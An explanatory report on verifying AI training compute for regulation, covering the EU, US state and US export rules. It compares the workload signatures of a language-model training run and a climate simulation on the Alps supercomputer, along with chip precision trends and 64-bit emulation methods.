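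Some US states have passed their own laws. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. All of these developers must report serious incidents to the state's emergency office, and the largest must also publish their safety policies. New York's RAISE Act uses the same threshold. In both states, developers determine for themselves whether they have passed it.

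### How a regulator could check the figure

Erben and colleagues examine two ways a developer could break the EU rules. It could report a run but understate its size, or not report the run at all.

To catch understatement, the proposal would require every developer to calculate its training compute twice, once from the model and once from the hardware. The Commission would treat a difference of more than a factor of ten as evidence of a violation. It could also make its own estimate from the energy the developer reports, and ask for the numbers behind each calculation. It already has the legal power to request those numbers, so this check would be cheap and could begin at once.

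Comparing the two estimates would mostly catch mistakes. Honest estimates by the two methods can differ by a factor of two, so a developer whose run took 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP could report half of that, which is below the threshold, and any mismatch between the estimates would look normal. A developer could hide the fraud better by understating the training data and the chip-hours by the same factor, so that the two estimates agree. Erben and colleagues accept that comparing documents cannot expose this kind of fraud. To detect it, the regulator or someone it trusts would need access to the hardware.

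A cloud provider could supply an independent figure. Records showing that a customer rented tens of thousands of chips on a fast network for several months would be evidence of a large training run, and the chip-hours would set an upper limit on its size. But about 75% of data centres are outside Europe, where the Commission cannot simply order a provider to hand over records. The provider may not be independent either, since Google DeepMind's computing belongs to Google. A developer could also split its work among several providers so that none has a complete record. Erben and colleagues suggest that developers could voluntarily ask their providers for the records and submit them as proof. An honest company might well do that to avoid suspicion.

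The regulator could also work backwards from the finished model, looking more closely at any that scores unusually well on a range of tests for its declared compute. I think high scores would only be a reason to ask questions, because the link between compute and any single test is weak, and a developer with better data or algorithms would look the same as one that had lied about its compute.

Undeclared training runs are harder to monitor because there is no reported figure to check. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators keep a map of large clusters and their owners, starting with what companies announce. Meta, for example, said it was acquiring 350,000 H100s. Employees of developers and cloud companies could also report violations, and they may be the only people outside management who know both that a run took place and how large it was. The AI Act already extends EU whistleblower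 protection to them.

### Rules for cloud and chip suppliers

Banks have to verify their customers' identities, and several governments and researchers have proposed the same requirement for companies that rent out computing. The US Commerce Department proposed such a rule in January 2024. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2024), American cloud providers would have to verify the identity of foreign customers and report them to the department. They would also have to report any transaction with a foreign person that could result in the training of a large AI model with potential for malicious cyber activity. These duties would extend to foreign companies that resell American cloud services.

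The Department of Commerce has apparently never finished the rule. AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, lists it as proposed and not enacted in the entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, which is based on a copy of the text collected in March 2025. The rule kept part of its legal basis when Executive Order 14110 ended. Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence* explains that the proposal also carries out a 2021 order on foreign cyberattacks. Even if adopted, the rule would exempt American customers, who include most of the largest developers.

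In November 2026 the United States introduced a different customer check through its controls on chip exports. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had previously advised that renting out computing capacity was not an export, because the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls the change a significant shift and notes that the bureau had earlier supported a bill to give it this authority, apparently because it thought it needed new legislation. According to BIS (2026), the aim is to stop companies from avoiding the limits on chip shipments by renting the same chips in a third country.

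The rule took effect on 19 November. A chip supplier now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre, anywhere in the world, will provide more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to a company headquartered in China or another restricted country. Total processing performance is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it processes. An H100 has 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800, units, so the limit is equivalent to roughly 760 H100s. In 90 days, 760 H100s could do about 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP at 40% utilisation, a quarter of the EU's threshold. The limit is low enough to cover any customer that could train a leading model in a reasonable time.

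Suppliers have to ask foreign data centres whether any of their customers come from restricted countries. If a data centre refuses to answer, the government presumes that the supplier knew of a prohibited use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Data centres therefore have a strong reason to keep proper customer records, because they may not get chips without them. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that the licence requirement also applies when someone else uses the computing to train or supply models for a restricted company. To comply, a supplier would have to learn something about the job as well as the customer.

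Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient has its headquarters in the United States. Exempt shipments still require reports. Katten says the recipient must file them monthly, while Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) assigns this duty to the exporter.

| Rule | Who reports | What they report | Who receives or can check it |
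|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (rescinded January 2025) | Developers; owners of clusters | Training above 10²⁶ FLOP; clusters above 10²⁰ FLOP/s | Commerce Department |
| EU AI Act | Developers | General-purpose models above 10²⁵ FLOP, with evidence | European Commission, which can demand documents |
| California's law | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations | Safety policies and serious incidents | The state and, for published policies, the public |
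| US cloud customer rule (proposed 2024) | Cloud providers and foreign resellers | Foreign customers; foreign training of certain large models | Commerce Department |
| US remote-access rule (November 2026) | Chip suppliers and data centres that need a licence | Restricted-country customers above about 760 H100s | Bureau of Industry and Security |

### Whether it is enough to know the customer

Arguably, a government does not need to identify computing jobs at all. A run the size of Grok 4's takes about 350 million chip-hours, which would cost between $0.5 billion and $1 billion at Denain and Wu's rental prices. Very few organisations can pay that, and nobody rents 160,000 chips anonymously. Erben and colleagues also note that relatively few actors currently have access to clusters big enough for a run above the EU threshold. If cloud companies identified their large customers and the government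 kept a list of large chip owners, the two lists together would include nearly everyone who could train a leading model, and the government could then talk to each of them.

This works well for ruling companies out, because a company that never had the chips cannot have done the run. It works less well at lower thresholds, because a run of 10²⁵ FLOP costs only about $10–21 million at the same prices, and Erben and colleagues cite $7 million. Even MiniMax, which is far smaller than OpenAI, spent $141 million on research computing in a year, enough for at least six such runs. Erben and colleagues recommend raising the EU threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP, mainly because the current one covers too many models for the regulator to examine properly. A higher threshold would also shorten the list of possible customers.

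Customer checks also cannot cover a company that trains on its own chips, because it has no provider to check it. Google, Meta and SpaceX all do this, so a government would have to rely on a register of chip owners to monitor some of the most capable developers.

The larger difficulty is that most companies on such a list would have a good explanation for their chips. Cloud companies rent them out, national laboratories use them for scientific computing, and companies with popular chatbots need many just to answer users. Meta had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025, and by Epoch's middle estimate about 830,000 of them worked on recommendations and other parts of its main business. Those 830,000 chips are five times what Grok 4's training run needed. A regulator that checked Meta's identity still wouldn't know whether the company had used a fifth of them to secretly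 train a language model for three months. Meta also trains its recommendation models on thousands of GPUs, so even if the regulator could prove that some of the chips were being used for training, it would still have to find out what kind of model they were training.

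## How a language model run and a climate simulation use the same machine

In 2025, researchers trained a language model and simulated the Earth's climate on the same supercomputer, Alps, at the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre in Lugano. Alps has 10,752 Nvidia GH200 chips, each of which combines an H100 GPU with an ordinary processor. The language model, Apertus, has 70 billion parameters, and its developers trained it on up to 4,096 chips. The climate team used 8,192 chips to run ICON, a weather and climate model from German and Swiss institutions, on a grid of cells about 1.25 kilometres across.

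The chips were identical, so any difference a monitor could have measured came from the jobs. Those differences are large when measured inside the chips but much smaller when measured from outside the building.

The operators can also move chips from one kind of work to the other. Coles, Schuppli and colleagues (2026) explain in *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* that Alps hosts separate platforms for weather and climate, other scientific simulation, and machine learning. Only software separates the platforms, so staff can reassign chips by changing labels and reconfiguring the machines. They did this to give the Apertus team extra chips temporarily so it could meet a release deadline. An inspector who confirmed on Monday that some chips belonged to the climate platform would therefore not know what they were running on Friday.

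### One step of training

Training repeats a single step hundreds of thousands of times. For Apertus, a step went roughly like this:

1. The chips load a batch of text. In tests on 4,096 chips, a batch was 16.8 million tokens.
2. In the forward pass, each copy of the model predicts the next token at every position in its part of the batch. Nearly all of this work consists of multiplying large tables of numbers (matrices).
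3. The backward pass produces the gradients, which are the changes to the parameters that would improve the predictions.
4. The chips add up the gradients from all copies of the model, so that every copy makes the same change.
5. Each chip updates its share of the parameters, and the next step begins.

Every 250 steps, the cluster also saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model's current state from which training can resume after a failure.

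Coles and colleagues measured about 723 tokens per second on each chip. At that speed, 4,096 chips finish a batch in about 5.7 seconds and save a checkpoint every 24 minutes. The training data came to 15 trillion tokens, or about 900,000 batches of this size.

As with Megatron-Turing, the developers spread each copy of the model over many chips and ran many copies side by side. The four chips in each server shared every matrix multiplication, and different servers held different layers. Exchanging gradients between copies was the hardest part to scale and, once the software was stable, the main limit on speed. Each copy has 70 billion gradients, or 140 gigabytes at two bytes each, and no copy can start the next step until the gradients from all copies have been summed. The developers reduced the delay by combining many small exchanges into fewer large ones and by sending data while other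 calculations continued.

### One step of a climate simulation

A climate simulation also repeats one step many times, but it calculates the weather a few seconds later instead of improving a set of parameters. Klocke, Frauen and colleagues (2025), in *Computing the Full Earth System at 1 km Resolution*, describe the ICON run in enough detail to follow the same kind of sequence:

1. Before the run starts, the software divides the globe into 336 million triangles with 90 layers of atmosphere above each one, which makes 30 billion cells. On 8,192 chips, each chip gets a patch of about 41,000 triangles.
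2. For every cell, the chip calculates how wind, pressure and temperature change according to the equations of motion. It then adds physical processes such as cloud formation, sunlight and turbulence.
3. The chip sends the values at the edge of its patch to the chips that hold the neighbouring patches, and receives theirs.
4. The simulated clock moves forward by 10 seconds, and the next step begins.

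The climate simulation periodically writes selected results to disk. It can also save its full state in restart files, which serve the same purpose as checkpoints in AI training.

ICON on Alps simulated 91.8 days of climate per day of running time, so each atmosphere step took about 0.11 seconds. The ocean changes more slowly, so it advances in steps of 60 simulated seconds. The team ran the ocean model on the ordinary processors in the same GH200 chips, which would otherwise have been mostly idle. The atmosphere and the ocean exchange energy, water and carbon every ten simulated minutes.

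A finer grid needs shorter time steps to keep the calculation stable. Halving the width of the triangular cells quadruples their number and doubles the number of steps, so the work grows eightfold. This is why climate scientists can use a machine as large as Alps. The 1.25-kilometre version tracks nearly a trillion values and did not fit on fewer than 2,048 chips.

### Calculation per byte

A chip can be short of arithmetic speed or short of data. To find out which, engineers use arithmetic intensity, the number of FLOP a program does for each byte it moves between the chip and its memory. An H100 can do about 989 teraFLOP/s with 16-bit numbers, and its memory can deliver about 3.35 terabytes per second:

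989 × 10¹² FLOP/s ÷ 3.35 × 10¹² bytes/s ≈ 295 FLOP per byte

The chip's balance point is 295 FLOP per byte. A program that does more than this is compute-bound: it keeps the arithmetic units busy and leaves some memory bandwidth unused. A program below the balance point is memory-bound, because the arithmetic units have to wait for data.

Training is mostly far above the balance point. Suppose the chip multiplies two matrices with 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns. Each number in the result takes 8,192 multiplications and about as many additions. The chip reads two matrices and writes one, at two bytes per number:

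calculation: 2 × 8,192³ ≈ 1.1 × 10¹² FLOP

data: 3 × 8,192² × 2 bytes ≈ 4.0 × 10⁸ bytes

intensity: about 2,700 FLOP per byte

At top speed, the arithmetic takes 1.1 milliseconds and moving the data takes 0.12 milliseconds. The ratio is this high because the chip uses every number it reads thousands of times. (The calculation assumes that the chip moves each number only once, which real programs come close to but do not quite achieve.)

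A typical grid update uses each number only a few times. Klocke and colleagues print a line from ICON's code that estimates the kinetic energy of the air in a triangular cell. The program takes the values on the triangle's three edges, multiplies each by a weight, and adds the results. That is three multiplications and two additions, or 5 FLOP. Two triangles share each edge, so the chip has to read only 1.5 new values per cell even if it reuses them perfectly. It also writes one value. With 64-bit numbers, which take up 8 bytes each, the data comes to 20 bytes:

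5 FLOP ÷ 20 bytes = 0.25 FLOP per byte

That is less than a thousandth of the balance point. The chip's memory can supply this line of code with enough data for only about 0.8 teraFLOP/s, however many FLOP/s the chip can do.

Comparing a 64-bit program with the chip's 16-bit speed is a little unfair. The GPU in a GH200 reaches 34 teraFLOP/s with 64-bit numbers, according to *SD3* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2026). At that speed, an H100's balance point is about 10 FLOP per byte, and the line from ICON is still 40 times lower.

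Some AI work is memory-bound too. When a language model answers a single user, the chip reads every parameter from memory to produce each token. It does 2 FLOP per parameter, and a 16-bit parameter takes up 2 bytes, so the intensity is about 1 FLOP per byte. Companies raise the intensity by answering many users at once. The parameter update at the end of each training step is also memory-bound, because the chip does only a few operations on each number it reads. Low intensity therefore suggests that a chip is not training at that moment, but the chip could still be running a language model rather than a climate simulation.

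### Precision

The two jobs need different levels of numerical precision. Training a language model tolerates small rounding errors, so 16-bit or even 8-bit numbers are enough. In a simulation, every step starts from the result of the previous one, so errors can build up. Liang and colleagues warn that reducing precision in a weather model can cause numbers to overflow or make neighbouring cells oscillate.

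Govett, Bah and colleagues (2024), in *Exascale Computing and Data Handling*, explain that most parts of a weather or climate model now use 32-bit numbers, though the physics and some other parts often require 64 bits. Some calculations can use 16 bits. Liang and colleagues changed most of the heaviest calculations in their own model from 64 to 32 bits, which halves the data and so greatly helps a memory-bound program. The gap in precision between the two fields is narrowing a little, but a job that spends most of its time on 64-bit arithmetic is very unlikely to be training a language model.

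### What the limits do to power and utilisation

The Apertus run used much more of the chips' arithmetic capacity than ICON did. Each chip processed 723 tokens per second, which at 6 FLOP per parameter per token is about 304 teraFLOP/s, or 31% of the chip's top 16-bit speed. ICON's core calculations used about half of the available memory bandwidth, or roughly 2 terabytes per second on each chip. If they do between 0.25 and 1 FLOP per byte, each chip did between 0.5 and 2 teraFLOP/s, at most 0.2% of the same top speed.

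This is normal for a climate model. Govett and colleagues cite a 2017 finding that most models of this kind used less than 5% of the top speed of ordinary processors. A low share of top speed doesn't mean the chips are idle. Common monitoring tools report "GPU utilisation", the share of time the GPU is running any program, and this can be close to 100% for both jobs.

Arithmetic uses a lot of power, so a chip that is training a model runs close to its power limit. On Alps, the GPU and the ordinary processor in each chip share a limit of 660 watts. Coles and colleagues report that training reached this limit before the chips got too hot. Training got faster when they turned on a setting that slows the memory slightly and gives the saved power to the arithmetic units.

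The climate simulation, by contrast, left GPU power to spare. Klocke and colleagues write that the atmosphere model in ICON does not need the GPU's full power, because most of it would go to arithmetic units that are waiting for data. They could therefore give more power to the ordinary processors, which simulate the ocean. A power reading from the GPU alone should show the difference between the two jobs, but a reading from the whole chip might show a much smaller difference, because the processor may use much of the power that the GPU leaves.

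The power also rises and falls with each training step. According to *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), it is high during the forward and backward passes and low while the chips exchange gradients. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) states that an H100 draws up to 700 watts when busy and about 100 watts when idle, and that a typical step lasts one to ten seconds. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models for Reducing Uncertainty in AI Training Energy* (2025) includes a recording of eight servers training a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, in which the power forms a square wave with regular drops on all the servers.

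*EasyRider* (2026) reports that large training clusters can lose 80–95% of their load within a fraction of a second. The drops are smaller if the chips keep calculating while they exchange data. The effect of saving a checkpoint also varies. Power falls sharply when all the chips stop to save the model, as *Reshaping Checkpoint-Induced Power Variations Through Inference Workload Scheduling* (2026) describes, but the Apertus team saved its checkpoints in the background and saw only a small dip in speed.

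A climate simulation repeats different operations at different intervals. In the ICON run on Alps, the basic step took 0.11 seconds, much less than a training step. But the atmosphere and the ocean exchanged data every 6.5 seconds, close to the 5.7 seconds of an Apertus step. *From single storms to large-scale waves* (Prein, Pothapakula and colleagues, 2026) describes a run of a different version of ICON on Alps that recalculated the effect of radiation only at every eighteenth step, which works out to about every four seconds at the reported speed. These operations may hardly affect the power draw, but a monitor could not identify training just by looking for a cycle of a few seconds.

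### Network and storage

Both jobs need a fast network, but they send data in different patterns. Training sums the gradients from every copy of the model, which combines data from chips all over the cluster. In the simulation, a chip mostly exchanges data with the few chips that hold neighbouring patches. When the simulation runs on 8,192 chips, only about 2% of the triangles lie at the edge of a patch. A chip that sends every atmospheric value for them in 64-bit numbers sends about 7 megabytes at a time. A model copy's 140 gigabytes of gradients are a much larger load, even when many chips share them. However, ICON's ocean includes an equation that covers the whole globe at once and requires communication between all the processors involved.

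The simulation loses more efficiency than the language model when spread over more chips, because each chip has less to calculate between exchanges of data. When Klocke and colleagues went from 2,048 to 20,480 chips on JUPITER, a newer German supercomputer with the same type of chip, the simulation ran only 4.5 times as fast. Apertus kept about 80% of its efficiency when its developers went from 32 to 4,096 chips. Climate scientists therefore have good reason to use fewer chips for longer, unless they are trying to set a record. Prein and colleagues used 960 chips and say they chose that number for efficiency.

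Training a language model can involve less storage traffic than one might expect. The tokenised text for Apertus took up only 63 terabytes, and reading it all once over two months requires an average of about 12 megabytes per second, which a laptop could manage. Coles and colleagues still had trouble with storage because thousands of processes were reading small pieces at the same time and other users' jobs interfered.

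The climate model produces far more data than it reads. Storing a single quantity, such as temperature, for all 30 billion atmospheric cells takes about 120 gigabytes in 32-bit numbers. If the team saved that quantity for every simulated hour, ICON on Alps would write about 270 terabytes per real day. Govett and colleagues say that saving everything is no longer possible or affordable, so scientists choose what to keep.

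Checkpoints and restart files look more alike, because in both fields a large cluster regularly writes a huge file in one go. A checkpoint of a 70-billion-parameter model is typically about 1 terabyte, because it includes the parameters and running averages for each of them. The restart files for the weather model of Liang and colleagues total 1.5 terabytes, and those for ICON total about 17.5 terabytes.

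| | Apertus on Alps | ICON at 1.25 km on Alps |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Up to 4,096 | 8,192 |
| Precision | Mostly 16-bit | Mostly 32-bit and 64-bit |
| Arithmetic intensity | Thousands of FLOP per byte in large matrix products | Often below 1 FLOP per byte |
| What limits the chip | Arithmetic and power | Memory |
| Time per step | About 5.7 seconds | About 0.11 seconds |
| Main network traffic | Sums over all copies of the model | Values at the edges of patches, sent to neighbours |
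| Main storage traffic | Steady reading, regular checkpoints | Writing results, restart files |

### What looks the same from outside

Nearly everything in the table requires measurements from inside the machine. Someone who has only the invoice, the building plans or a count of the chips would see the same things in both cases:

- thousands of identical chips on a fast network, all working on one job
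- heavy power use that continues day and night for weeks
- a regular cycle, with large files written to disk at intervals
- little need for internet traffic while the job is running

Internet traffic can be a sign of a training job before it starts. The Apertus team sent websites so many requests, for example to check whether the owners allowed the use of their text, that internet providers raised alarms. The requests looked to them like an attack meant to overload other computers. But a developer could collect its data somewhere else, months earlier.

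Daily weather forecasting is easier to recognise than climate research because it follows a timetable. According to Liang and colleagues, the company TianJi has run its model twice a day since 2021, producing a ten-day forecast each time. Training runs and climate simulations don't need to start at the same hours every day, so they are harder for a monitor to tell apart.

### How the chip-hours compare

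Climate simulations have used more chips at once than many training runs, but usually for much less time. The most extreme case is ICON's speed record on JUPITER, which used 20,480 chips and reached 145.7 simulated days per day. Klocke and colleagues simulated only three hours of weather, which took 74 seconds excluding start-up, or about 420 chip-hours.

Longer runs are a better comparison. Prein and colleagues simulated slightly more than four years with cells 2.5 kilometres across. At a quarter of a simulated year per day, this took about 17 days on 960 chips, or 390,000 chip-hours. Training the 70-billion-parameter Apertus model took about 6 million chip-hours, and *Apertus* (2025) puts the computation at 6.74 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A later project, described in *Apertus 1.5* (2026), used about 2 million more chip-hours to continue training that model and a smaller one.

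Scientists would like to do much larger climate runs. Russo (2025), writing for the Swiss supercomputing centre, reports the team's estimate that simulating 30 years at 1.25 kilometres would take less than four months on Alps. Klocke and colleagues suggest using all of JUPITER for half a year to simulate two possible 30-year futures three times each.

| Job | Chips | Time | Chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
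| ICON speed record on JUPITER | 20,480 | 74 seconds | 420 |
| Four years at 2.5 km on Alps | 960 | 17 days | 390,000 |
| 13 months at 1.25 km on JUPITER (planned) | 20,480 | 2.7 days | 1.3 million |
| Apertus, 70 billion parameters | Up to 4,096 | About 3 months | 6 million |
| Training run at the EU threshold | 3,200 | 90 days | 7 million |
| 30 years at 1.25 km on Alps (estimate) | 8,192 | Just under 4 months | 23 million |
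| Six 30-year simulations on JUPITER (proposal) | About 24,000 | Half a year | 100 million |
| Training run the size of Grok 4's | 160,000 | 90 days | 350 million |

The planned 13-month run would take longer than 2.7 days if it used fewer chips, but it would need fewer chip-hours.

A regulator could mistake a climate simulation for a large training run. Suppose it learns that someone used 8,192 of these chips for four months, and it assumes the usual 40% utilisation. It would estimate a training run of about 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than three times the EU's threshold. If the chips were running ICON, they did around 10²³ FLOP, less than 1% of the estimate, and the customer would have to prove this to the regulator.

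The very largest training runs are harder to confuse with climate simulations. No simulation in the table comes close to using 160,000 chips at once, and only the JUPITER proposal comes within a factor of four of Grok 4's chip-hours. Few supercomputing centres have the machines to run larger simulations. Training runs and climate simulations overlap most around the EU threshold.

### When the weather job is a training run

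A weather centre may itself be training a neural network. Since about 2022, researchers have built networks that learn to forecast from records of past weather. Govett and colleagues say that these networks forecast about as well as traditional models, with a fraction of the computing. The networks may do badly with extreme events that are rare or absent in the records. They also learn from data that physics-based models helped to produce, so forecasting centres still need to run simulations.

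Many centres therefore both run simulations and train AI models. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) has three grants of computing time on JUPITER. Its *Reaching JUPITER* lists two grants totalling 714,000 node-hours, mainly for simulations, and another of 350,000 node-hours to train a high-resolution forecasting network. A node has four chips, so the training grant is 1.4 million chip-hours. At the utilisation Apertus reached, that is enough for about 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly a quarter of Apertus's training compute.

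To train such a network, the chips load a batch of past weather maps and predict the weather some hours later. The remaining steps, from the backward pass to the parameter update, are the same as for a language model. The network also multiplies matrices of low-precision numbers, so its arithmetic intensity, power cycle and pattern of network traffic can be similar to a language model's. A monitor that reported "training" would be right, but the EU's rules for general-purpose models would not cover the network.

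A single job can also use both methods. TianJi combines its physical forecasts with those of AI models, uses machine learning to weight each forecast, and steers its detailed simulation with the result. Govett and colleagues expect neural networks to replace some physics calculations inside climate models. Such a simulation would alternate between memory-bound grid updates and a network's forward pass, and a monitor might see signs of both.

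The amount of data a job reads might help to tell the two kinds of training apart. ERA5, the standard record of past weather, has a grid spacing of about 31 kilometres, which means roughly 530,000 columns of air around the globe. If a network reads 80 values per column as 32-bit numbers, a single weather map takes up about 170 megabytes, while a whole Apertus batch of 16.8 million tokens takes up about 70 megabytes. With a one-kilometre grid, each map would take up about 160 gigabytes. Heavy reading throughout a training run would therefore be evidence that the data is not text, although training a video model would also require reading a lot of data.

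## Whether AI chips can be told apart, and what that would leave unsolved

Researchers ran a language model and a climate simulation on the same type of chip on the Alps supercomputer, so a list of its chips could not show which job they were doing. Such a list would be more useful if manufacturers made one kind of chip for AI and another for science. Chip designs have moved unevenly in that direction since 2024, and many of the newest chips can still do both kinds of work. Even if the two kinds were completely separate, a monitor could not tell from the list whether an AI chip was training a model or running a finished one.

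### From general processors to AI chips

An ordinary processor (CPU) can switch quickly between very different tasks. Most of its area goes to circuits that fetch instructions, predict which will come next and keep data nearby, so only a small part does arithmetic. A GPU has thousands of simple arithmetic units, and each set of control circuits directs many of them to carry out the same instruction on different numbers. This design works well for processing images, simulating airflow and running neural networks, which all repeat one calculation many times, but poorly for programs that must treat each piece of data differently.

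Nvidia's data-centre GPUs also contain tensor cores, which only multiply small matrices and add up the results. In Google's TPU, a large grid of multipliers does most of the computation, and each multiplier passes its result directly to its neighbour. The most specialised chips only run neural networks that have already been trained. Nvidia now offers racks of one such design, the Groq 3 LPX, to speed up inference alongside its GPUs.

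A specialised chip is faster partly because it spends less time and energy on instructions and can use numbers with fewer digits. The area of a multiplier grows roughly with the square of the number of digits it handles. A 64-bit number has 53 binary digits of precision, and the 8-bit format common in AI has 4. Since 53² ÷ 4² is about 176, a designer can fit well over a hundred 8-bit multipliers in the space of one 64-bit multiplier, leaving aside the circuits around them. But a program that needs 64-bit precision, about 16 decimal digits, cannot use those small multipliers directly.

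### 64-bit speed by chip generation

If AI chips are becoming useless for science, their 64-bit speed should be falling relative to their 16-bit speed. Nvidia publishes both figures, but not always on the same basis. Its data sheet for the H100 lists 1,979 teraFLOP/s for 16-bit numbers, with an asterisk. Tübingen ML Cloud, a university computing service, explains that on the A100 such starred figures assume "sparsity", where half the numbers in a matrix are zeros in a regular pattern and the chip skips them. Ordinary training gets half the starred speed. Comparing the A100's plain figure with the H100's starred one would make the ratio of 16-bit to 64-bit speed appear to have doubled, when it hardly changed.

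The table lists speeds without sparsity. The A100 figures come from Nvidia's product page. For the B200 and B300, Nvidia gives totals for eight chips, which agree with the single-chip speeds in *Double-Precision Matrix Multiplication Emulation via Ozaki-II Scheme with FP8 Quantization* (Uchino, Ozaki and Imamura, 2026). The last row comes from Nvidia's page on Rubin, the generation after the B300.

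| Chip | 64-bit (teraFLOP/s) | 16-bit (teraFLOP/s) | 8-bit (trillion operations per second) | 16-bit ÷ 64-bit | 8-bit ÷ 64-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 19.5 | 312 | 624 | 16 | 32 |
| H100 | 67 | 989 | 1,979 | 15 | 30 |
| B200 | 37 | 2,250 | 4,500 | 61 | 122 |
| B300 | 1.25 | 2,250 | 4,500 | 1,800 | 3,600 |
| Rubin | 33 | 4,000 | 17,500 | 121 | 530 |

The 64-bit column gives each chip's highest speed. On the A100 and H100, only the tensor cores reach that speed, and other 64-bit arithmetic runs half as fast.

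From the A100 to the H100, 64-bit (FP64) and 16-bit speed both increased. With the B200, Nvidia more than doubled the 16-bit speed but cut the 64-bit speed by almost half. With the B300, it removed nearly all the 64-bit hardware. Lockwood, who keeps technical notes on supercomputing, writes that the chip has "essentially no FP64 performance". Someone looking at this data in 2025 could reasonably have predicted that the two kinds of chip would keep growing more different.

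Nvidia's Rubin GPU reversed part of this. It has 26 times the 64-bit speed of the B300, and Nvidia (2026) promotes its "native double-precision (FP64) performance" as a reason for scientists to buy it. The company names the Leibniz Supercomputing Centre in Germany and two American national laboratories among the future users, and it sells the same GPU to AI companies.

AMD has divided its product line more clearly. *FP64 Performance and the Limits of Ozaki Emulation on HPC Systems*, by Świrydowicz, Malaya and colleagues at AMD (2026), reports that the company's MI455X does only 5 teraFLOP/s with 64-bit numbers. AMD (2026) projects that the MI430X, its chip for scientific computing, will do 200 teraFLOP/s, though the real speed could differ. If AI companies bought only the MI455X and laboratories bought only the MI430X, sales records would be strong evidence of what a building was for. But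 a laboratory could also use the MI430X to train a language model, since AMD claims leading low-precision AI performance for it too, according to Wccftech's *AMD MI430X Is The “Highest Performance” FP64 GPU Ever Built*.

### Why simulations need the extra digits

Suppose the air in one cell of a climate model is at 288 kelvin (15°C) and should warm by one degree over a day. With ten-second steps, the program makes 8,640 additions of about 0.000116 degrees each. The standard 16-bit format has 11 binary digits of precision, so near 288 it can only represent temperatures a quarter of a degree apart. Each addition rounds back to 288, so the simulated air never warms.

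In 32-bit numbers, the possible temperatures are about 0.00003 degrees apart, so the program adds 0.000122 at each step and the air warms by 1.05 degrees instead of 1. With 64-bit numbers, the error is far too small to matter. A programmer can avoid some of the loss by storing only the much smaller difference from a typical temperature, but each part of a model needs its own check.

Training can tolerate more rounding because later steps can correct earlier errors. Each batch of text is a sample, so another batch would have produced somewhat different gradients anyway. If rounding pushes a parameter slightly too far, the gradients from later batches can push it back. A simulation isn't corrected against the real atmosphere while it runs. Rounding can still erase the tiny changes that training makes to larger parameters, so developers commonly keep a 32-bit copy of each parameter and use 16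 or 8 bits for the matrix multiplications.

### A weak 64-bit chip can still simulate the climate

A climate scientist would lose less by using a chip with slow 64-bit arithmetic than its 64-bit speed suggests. On the line of ICON code that estimates kinetic energy, an H100 reaches only 0.84 teraFLOP/s, because its memory cannot supply data any faster. The B300's memory is more than twice as fast, at 7.7 terabytes per second. Although the B300 is limited to 1.2 teraFLOP/s of 64-bit arithmetic, it should run this line about 40% faster than the H100. Rubin should run it nearly six times as fast as the H100.

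This holds only for code that does very little calculation per byte. In 64-bit arithmetic, the H100 is faster than the B300 above about 0.36 FLOP per byte, and a program limited only by arithmetic would run about 28 times slower on the B300. Many scientific programs fall between these extremes. Świrydowicz and colleagues measured 131 pieces of code from eleven scientific programs and benchmarks on an earlier AMD chip, and found that memory limited most of them. They projected that on newer chips, a shortage of 64-bit arithmetic would limit more of the code, about 50 of the 131 pieces on Rubin and about 100 on the MI455X.

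Scientists can also stop using 64-bit numbers where they don't need them. Liang and colleagues moved most of the heaviest calculations in their weather model to 32 bits, and the B300 has the same 32-bit speed as the B200. A weather centre that does this could buy a chip that Nvidia designed for AI and lose little speed.

### Building 64-bit results from 8-bit arithmetic

For calculations that do need 64 bits, mathematicians have found ways to get the result from low-precision hardware. The best known is the Ozaki scheme, which Lockwood describes in *Ozaki scheme* as a family of methods that companies promote so that people who run simulations can keep using AI GPUs.

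The first version works like long multiplication. Suppose a calculator handles only two-digit numbers and someone wants 1,234 × 5,678. They can split the numbers into 12 and 34, and 56 and 78, then do four small multiplications:

(12 × 56) × 10,000 + (12 × 78 + 34 × 56) × 100 + 34 × 78 = 7,006,652

The computer does this to whole matrices. It splits each 64-bit matrix into seven or eight "slices" of 8-bit integers, multiplies the slices on the tensor cores and adds up the results. If each of the two matrices has eight slices, this takes up to 64 multiplications, though the program can skip those that would not affect the answer.

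The second version, Ozaki-II, uses remainders and needs fewer multiplications. To find 17 × 23, the computer can use small numbers to work out the remainders the answer leaves when divided by 7, 8 and 9. These are 6, 7 and 4, and 391 is the only number below 7 × 8 × 9 = 504 that leaves all three. Uchino and colleagues calculate that full 64-bit precision requires at least 14 divisors, and so 14 multiplications of 8-bit integer matrices.

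Nvidia then cut the 8-bit integer speed as well, from 4,500 trillion operations per second on the B200 to 150 on the B300, because AI developers had moved to 8-bit and 4-bit floating-point numbers. Uchino and colleagues responded with a version for 8-bit floating point. It does three multiplications for each of 12 divisors, or 36 in total. On Rubin, 36 multiplications at 17,500 teraFLOP/s would still take less time than one multiplication at 33 teraFLOP/s.

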